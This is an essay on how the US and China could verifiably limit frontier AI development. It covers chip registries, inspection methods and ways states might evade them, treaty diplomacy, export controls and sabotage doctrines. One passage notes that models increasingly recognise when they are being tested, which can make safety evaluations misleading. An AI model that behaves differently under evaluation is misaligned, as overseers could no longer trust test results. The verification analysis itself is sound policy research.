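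Faster calculation shortens these times. Scher and colleagues give two years for 16 chips because they assume each chip does 8-bit arithmetic at half its top speed, or about 10^15 useful FLOP a second. At that rate, 1,000 chips would need 12 days. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two, so new chip designs would not directly avoid the limit. But they fit the same computing power into a smaller building that uses less electricity and is easier to hide.

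Better training methods are a bigger problem. The draft assumes they cut the FLOP needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, which is close to the rate Carlsmith cites. The table shows how long it would take to match a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today.

| Years of progress in training methods | 1,000 chips at 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second | 16 chips at 4 × 10^14 | 16 chips at 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
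| None | 29 days | 5 years | 2 years |
| One | 10 days | 603 days | 241 days |
| Two | 3 days | 201 days | 80 days |
| Three | 1 day | 67 days | 27 days |

To preserve the five-year wait, governments would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself. The technical body could lower the thresholds, but inspectors can't register every home computer, so the draft also restricts research.

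### Finding the chips

Inspectors would begin with declared data centres. They would count the chips, compare a sample with the register, and install cameras so that nobody could secretly remove or swap any. The IAEA already works this way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Missing chips would reveal cheating, as would sales records that didn't match the register. Checking sales records is promising because so few companies make AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one company makes all the most advanced chip-printing machines, three make the necessary memory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors.

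Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that governments willing to give inspectors access could set up a chip registry and physical inspections within a year. They think a method to check remotely where chips are is two to four years away. Servers in known places would send a chip signals, and the delay before it responded would show roughly how far away it was. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key, so a cheat who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

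The obvious way to cheat is to keep a data centre off the register. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outside analysts can mostly detect sites with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling plants. Smaller sites are harder to identify because the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. A state that deliberately conceals a site might be able to hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Analysts have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would still be unaccounted for after a more thorough search. Their 10,000-chip figure comes from one open study, though, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

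*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the suggestion that a state could hide its chips under the sea. It finds that the state could manage power and cooling for 100,000 H100s there, but not repairs. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Technicians can't reach even a loose cable in a sealed capsule on the seabed. Satellites could also spot the construction work. But Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely build underground or disguise a data centre as a factory, so ruling out the sea doesn't make hidden chips much easier to find.

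The best way to detect violations is to track chips rather than look for data centers. This should work well for chips made after an agreement begins, because they would be registered at the factory. Chips sold earlier would be harder to track. A country violating the agreement could hide some of them, but it couldn't easily replace them as they wore out or became outdated.

The importance of a hidden site depends on the treaty's compute limit. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 hidden chips would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days, but would need eight years to pass 10^27 FLOP, the limit in two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. A high limit is easier to enforce at first, but it permits far more capable models, and better training methods weaken it as quickly as they weaken a low one.

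### Showing what known chips are doing

Most declared chips would go on running existing models, and inspectors would have to confirm that they weren't training new ones. One way would be for the operator to log every job and for inspectors to repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trusted. If a log entry were false, the repeated job would give a different result, and unexplained power use would suggest that a job was missing from the log. If the log accounted for nearly all of a site's computing, too little would be left for a large training run.

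Another method is to restrict the connections between chips. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange large updates to the model, whereas a chatbot needs to send out only text. Engineers could group chips into pods of about 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to everything else. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. A third method is to seal each AI chip in a box with a small secure processor that records or restricts the chip's work. The chip would destroy itself if someone opened the box.

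Scher and Thiergart think pods would need only minor changes to existing technology. They estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of sealed box in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They call building computers that both sides trust "a tall order". Each method has to work even against a state willing to spend billions to evade it. Such a state might, for example, make training 20% slower so that its power use looked like that of a chatbot. They want checks that would make a banned training run take more than 100 times as long.

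A cheat could also divide a training run among many small sites. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method that cut the communication between groups of chips about 500-fold in tests on small models. Methods like this also weaken the pod approach, because they can work over slow connections. The MIRI draft would ban further research on them, and it treats chips networked to work together as one cluster, wherever they are. That rule helps only if inspectors know about the connection. But spreading a run out doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. Sixty clusters of 16 chips would still take a month to reach 10^24 FLOP, and the cheat would have to obtain 960 chips without leaving a trail in the sales records.

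Governments may fear spying more than cheating. An inspector who can repeat a training job could steal the code and the model. In 2001, the United States rejected an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it thought inspectors would expose secrets without catching cheats. In 2020, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. The usual proposal for AI is a trusted computer that tells inspectors only whether a job matched the log, but each side would have to be sure the other had not built a back door into it. Pods avoid most of this problem because they reveal so little. That makes them the most realistic choice for an early agreement, even if better training methods later make them ineffective.

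### Confirming the safety tests

If an agreement allowed a model into use only after it passed safety tests, a developer could test a harmless model and release another. To prevent this, inspectors could test the model in a protected part of a chip that runs only software both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. They would then check that the model in use was identical to the one they had tested. A developer that broke the chip's protection could still fake a match.

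Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this soon, but they doubt that existing chips could resist a capable state and warn that the science of testing is immature. Scher adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a genuine result from the right model could still be misleading. Embedded evaluators would have this problem too.

Inspectors could combine these methods. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think a state could evade the first three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A defector exposed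 the Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, but only after it had run for some 15 years.

### Time to respond

Detecting a violation is useful only if the other side can still do something about it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI models but keep adding compute. At the start, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have more chips.

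The less time a country has to respond, the more closely it must monitor its rival. In Gan's main example, the agreement lasts about 19 months before the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If the two countries instead do equal amounts of safety research and can verify this, the agreement lasts about 25 months. All of these periods are much shorter than the five-year pause the AI Futures Project has proposed. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the durations are not forecasts, but the mechanism is plausible. It is also a good argument for limiting chip production during a pause, which the MIRI draft would allow.

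### Policing research

Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. MIRI's draft would let anyone own twice that many without registration, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small.

He replies that a small experiment is often not enough. Many ideas that work on a few chips fail on thousands, so someone cheating would eventually want a large cluster, where inspectors could look for unfamiliar training methods. The number of people able to advance the frontier is also small, probably in the tens of thousands at most, and most would obey a law against such work. Scher guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, the FLOP needed for a given capability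 would take at least ten years to fall to a third, instead of one year. But this estimate is speculative and assumes that people do the research. AI systems that can do the research need only chips, and Amodei says that recursive self-improvement is already speeding up AI.

Scher lists 28 possible ways to enforce such a ban. Some are mild, such as rewards for whistleblowers and training for researchers. Others include monitoring software on researchers' computers, sting operations and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable. He warns that governments could use these powers to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research. The danger is real, but it is smaller while the rules apply to a few thousand specialists. It would grow if dangerous AI became cheap enough for anyone to build.

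In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom suggested that technology might eventually let small groups devastate civilisation, in which case devastation would be almost certain unless governments became much better at preventing it. His example was a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from common materials. One remedy he imagined was for everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones, while AI checked the recordings for signs of danger. Bostrom recognised that a government could use such a system for tyranny and did not call for building it now, but he argued that it might be worth accepting if the alternative was the end of civilisation.

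His argument doesn't justify that kind of surveillance for AI today, because frontier training still needs thousands of chips. The argument would be much stronger if a home computer were enough. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable even if it worked, and they want to restrict research early so that nobody has to consider it. But a research ban that only slows progress would postpone that choice, unless safety researchers used the time to make powerful AI less dangerous.

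## Whether the United States and China would agree

Inspectors can check only what governments have agreed to. A limit that left out either the United States or China would not end the race, but many people in Washington think the United States shouldn't seek an agreement.

### The case against an agreement

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of their argument in "Situational Awareness", a series of essays from June 2024. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Millions of copies of it would then make a decade of progress in a year or less and produce superintelligence. He expected this to give whoever owned it a decisive military advantage, and compared it to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the Iraqi army and lost only a few hundred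 soldiers. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence might be enough for a similar advantage.

Aschenbrenner considered a safety treaty fanciful. He argued that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that a lag of a few months could become permanent, so each would expect the other to break the agreement. Cold War arms treaties were more stable because they left each side with thousands of warheads, so a country gained little by cheating and building a few more. He wanted the United States to protect its laboratories from Chinese spies, keep a clear lead and use part of that lead to work on safety. The United States could offer China a share of the benefits once it was clearly winning.

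The Trump administration has reached a similar conclusion. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

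The argument is that AI gives decisive power to whoever leads and that China would not keep a deal, so the United States should stay ahead.

It is unclear what it means for one country to lead in AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that one country may have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories and vehicles. A country with higher benchmark scores still has to build drones and train soldiers to use them. An advantage matters only if it can defeat the other side's countermeasures and outlast the next model release. This is a good answer to alarm over a few months' lead in today's models, but a weaker one to Aschenbrenner, who expected recursive self-improvement to turn a small lead into a huge one. However, a country that races through that process is also more likely to lose control of the resulting AI. Bauschard notes that Amodei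 warns of this danger but assumes, when discussing China, that governments will command these systems like ordinary weapons.

Some evidence supports the second premise. *Local detours on a narrow path* uses China's record in technology, finance and energy to show how enforcement can fail there. For example, when Beijing let provinces approve coal power stations in late 2014, approvals soared because local officials wanted the investment. A Chinese laboratory backed by a provincial government might likewise exceed a limit that national leaders meant to keep.

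But enemies have made agreements before. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles and let inspectors watch. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. China has its own reason to doubt the United States, which left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Distrust therefore gives both sides a reason to insist on strict checks. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

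A practical problem with the third premise is that the lead over China is short. Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese projects. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and therefore probably requires a deal with China. He would pause American AI research first, to gain time and show Beijing the offer was serious, and resume as slowly as possible if China refused.

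Trying to stay ahead can also provoke the other side. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that China might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough.

American restraint might also slow China. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a method called distillation, or steal the models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American companies had less capable models, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This weakens the claim that China would carry on as before, but only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying.

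### Export controls

The United States tries to stay ahead mainly by restricting chip exports, and it greatly expanded these restrictions in October 2022. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers but too little compute, and that they have kept close partly by exploiting loopholes in the controls. Others think strict controls encourage China to develop competing technology that may end up better. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes this dispute. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

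Bessent's remarks in November partly support both sides. He said the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier model, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own. He thought those companies were probably many years behind.

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". These aims conflict. The controls slow China even without an agreement, but Washington could also offer to relax them in return for limits on AI development. If it refuses, it is asking China to accept those limits on top of the controls.

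### What China says it wants

The Chinese government has not offered to slow frontier development. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said that AI should remain under human control. But it said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposed attempts to obstruct them through technological monopolies and coercion. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, partly to help poorer countries use the technology. A national plan the next month aimed for 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. China does require companies to register public chatbots and assess their security before release, though mainly to control political content.

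China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September call for pacing as "fearmongering". *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) attributes this partly to China's opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy. Chinese academics were already suspicious of Anthropic. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had called for a slowdown days after reportedly filing to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

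Singer thinks China's position may change once its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That is plausible, since Beijing agreed to talks on AI risks less than two weeks after the "fearmongering" remark. But the trailing country always has reason to distrust a freeze proposed by the leading one.

### Amodei's ladder

Amodei used to think an agreement was unachievable. In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, because AI was so valuable and nobody could enforce a deal. By June, Anthropic was suggesting "a global coordination mechanism" loosely modelled on missile treaties, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. In September,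 Amodei made coordination with authoritarian governments the third step of his plan, "to the extent this is possible".

He now describes increasingly strict possible agreements: bans on narrow dangerous uses, testing before release, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and full pacing or a pause.

A ban on narrow uses is the easiest to agree on because neither government gives up anything it wants. For example, neither would benefit if a terrorist used AI to make a virus, so each has reason to prevent this even if it can't monitor the other. Testing before release is harder to agree on because it delays companies' releases and may keep a profitable model off the market, but other countries can at least see when a model goes on sale.

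A speed limit on recursive self-improvement applies to work done inside companies, where foreigners can't see it, and whoever breaks it gains a larger advantage with each generation of models. The limit is also hard to define because, as Amodei points out, companies have for years used AI for routine improvements such as making calculations on chips more efficient.

Full pacing or a pause would require the largest concessions from both countries. A freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead, while a rule that let China catch up first would end it. Nobody has yet worked out what pacing means in practice, as Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. The two governments might limit what models can do, how much computing power companies use for research, or how companies divide their resources between running current models and building new ones. They would have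 to agree on what to limit before they could negotiate how strict the limit should be.

LawAI, a legal research group, suggests that the United States and China could jointly run the world's best AI laboratory, so that both obtain the most powerful systems at the same time. This would reduce each country's fear of falling behind, but it would do little by itself to make the AI safe, and the United States would have to share the lead it is trying to protect.

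In December, Amodei said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he questioned whether it could last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz reported that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The two countries also agreed to strengthen crisis communications between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

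Before Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. If Xi understands this agreement as Bessent does, it covers far more than his 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

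The military agreement belongs on the lowest rung of Amodei's ladder because it restricts one use of AI, though Bessent mentioned no way to check compliance. An exchange of testing methods would prepare for the second rung, but it would not oblige either country to hold back a model that failed. The incident channel isn't on the ladder because it is meant to stop an accident from becoming a crisis. Nothing the two leaders have announced reaches the third or fourth rung, and none of it limits AI development.

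Other policies suggest that Washington doesn't yet want a stronger agreement. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said competition would not affect the military agreement. He may be right, because that agreement requires little of either side, but a limit on development would restrict the competition itself.

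The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had urged the two governments to begin discussing how to pace AI, though it did not expect a treaty. Small agreements can lead to larger ones, but progress was slow during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and first limited their long-range missiles in 1972. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

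Wider diplomacy has produced statements but no limits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm. By the Paris summit in February 2025, the focus had shifted to investment, and the United States and Britain refused to sign even a general declaration. The UN General Assembly has passed non-binding resolutions and created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. These meetings work by consensus. Most of the countries that attend have no frontier developers to restrain and want better access to AI, while the few that have them don't want outsiders to set their limits. In 2025, an American official told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised international control of AI.

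### Restraining those who refuse

Even if the United States and China agreed, other countries could build dangerous AI. MIRI proposes that the two countries lead a coalition that would control advanced chips and the factories that make them. Members would share computing power for approved uses, and richer members would help poorer ones with costs. Countries outside the coalition would lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and members could ban imports of AI services from them. Researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest. If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

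MIRI cites Iran and North Korea as historical examples. Sabotage repeatedly set back Iran's nuclear programme, but sanctions did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. The world has survived a nuclear North Korea, whereas MIRI believes that a single misaligned superintelligence would be fatal. MIRI also admits that better training methods could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips. The main objection is that the coalition needs China as a founding member, because without China it would amount to stricter export controls. The plan could therefore extend a US-China agreement to other countries, but it can't replace one.

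In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of restraint that needs no agreement. They argued that a state that tried to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, in the extreme, bomb data centres. The paper called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and said it already described the position of the great powers. It recommended that governments make the threat explicit and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

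A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project requires both sides to know what would trigger it. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but sabotage has to come before the dangerous AI exists, while progress towards it is gradual and mostly hidden. A government that waits too long may find that its rival has already copied the model elsewhere, and one that acts too early might bomb a nuclear power over a harmless training run. Sabotage may also gain little time. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. The threat could still make a government more willing to negotiate. But to carry it out at the right moment, a state would need much the same information about chips and training runs that an agreement's inspectors would collect.

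### Open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it after release. The best of these models, which are Chinese, are now only months behind the best closed ones. Some people conclude that restraint is futile, because whatever the companies with closed models hold back will soon be available to everyone.

That would be true if the makers of open-weight models stayed outside the agreement. If they were four months behind, for example, restraint by the closed companies alone would keep a dangerous capability out of general use for about four months, or somewhat longer if the open developers relied on distillation. But open developers have to train a model before releasing it, so a limit on large training runs can cover them too, provided China enforces it.

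Open-weight models that have already been released are a more lasting problem. Users can remove their safeguards, so if a released model can help someone make a biological weapon, testing later models won't change that. As training methods improve, people will also be able to make downloaded models more capable with fewer chips. Open-weight models therefore shorten the time restraint can last, though they don't make it futile. The more capable these models are when an agreement begins, the less it can prevent.

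### Public opinion

The American public would probably welcome slower AI development. In an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), which quotes the poll, adds that "too fast" was the majority answer in every political party and age group. But some people may have given that answer because they worry about their jobs or electricity bills rather than extinction. The question also did not mention a treaty or the possibility that the US would slow down while China did not.
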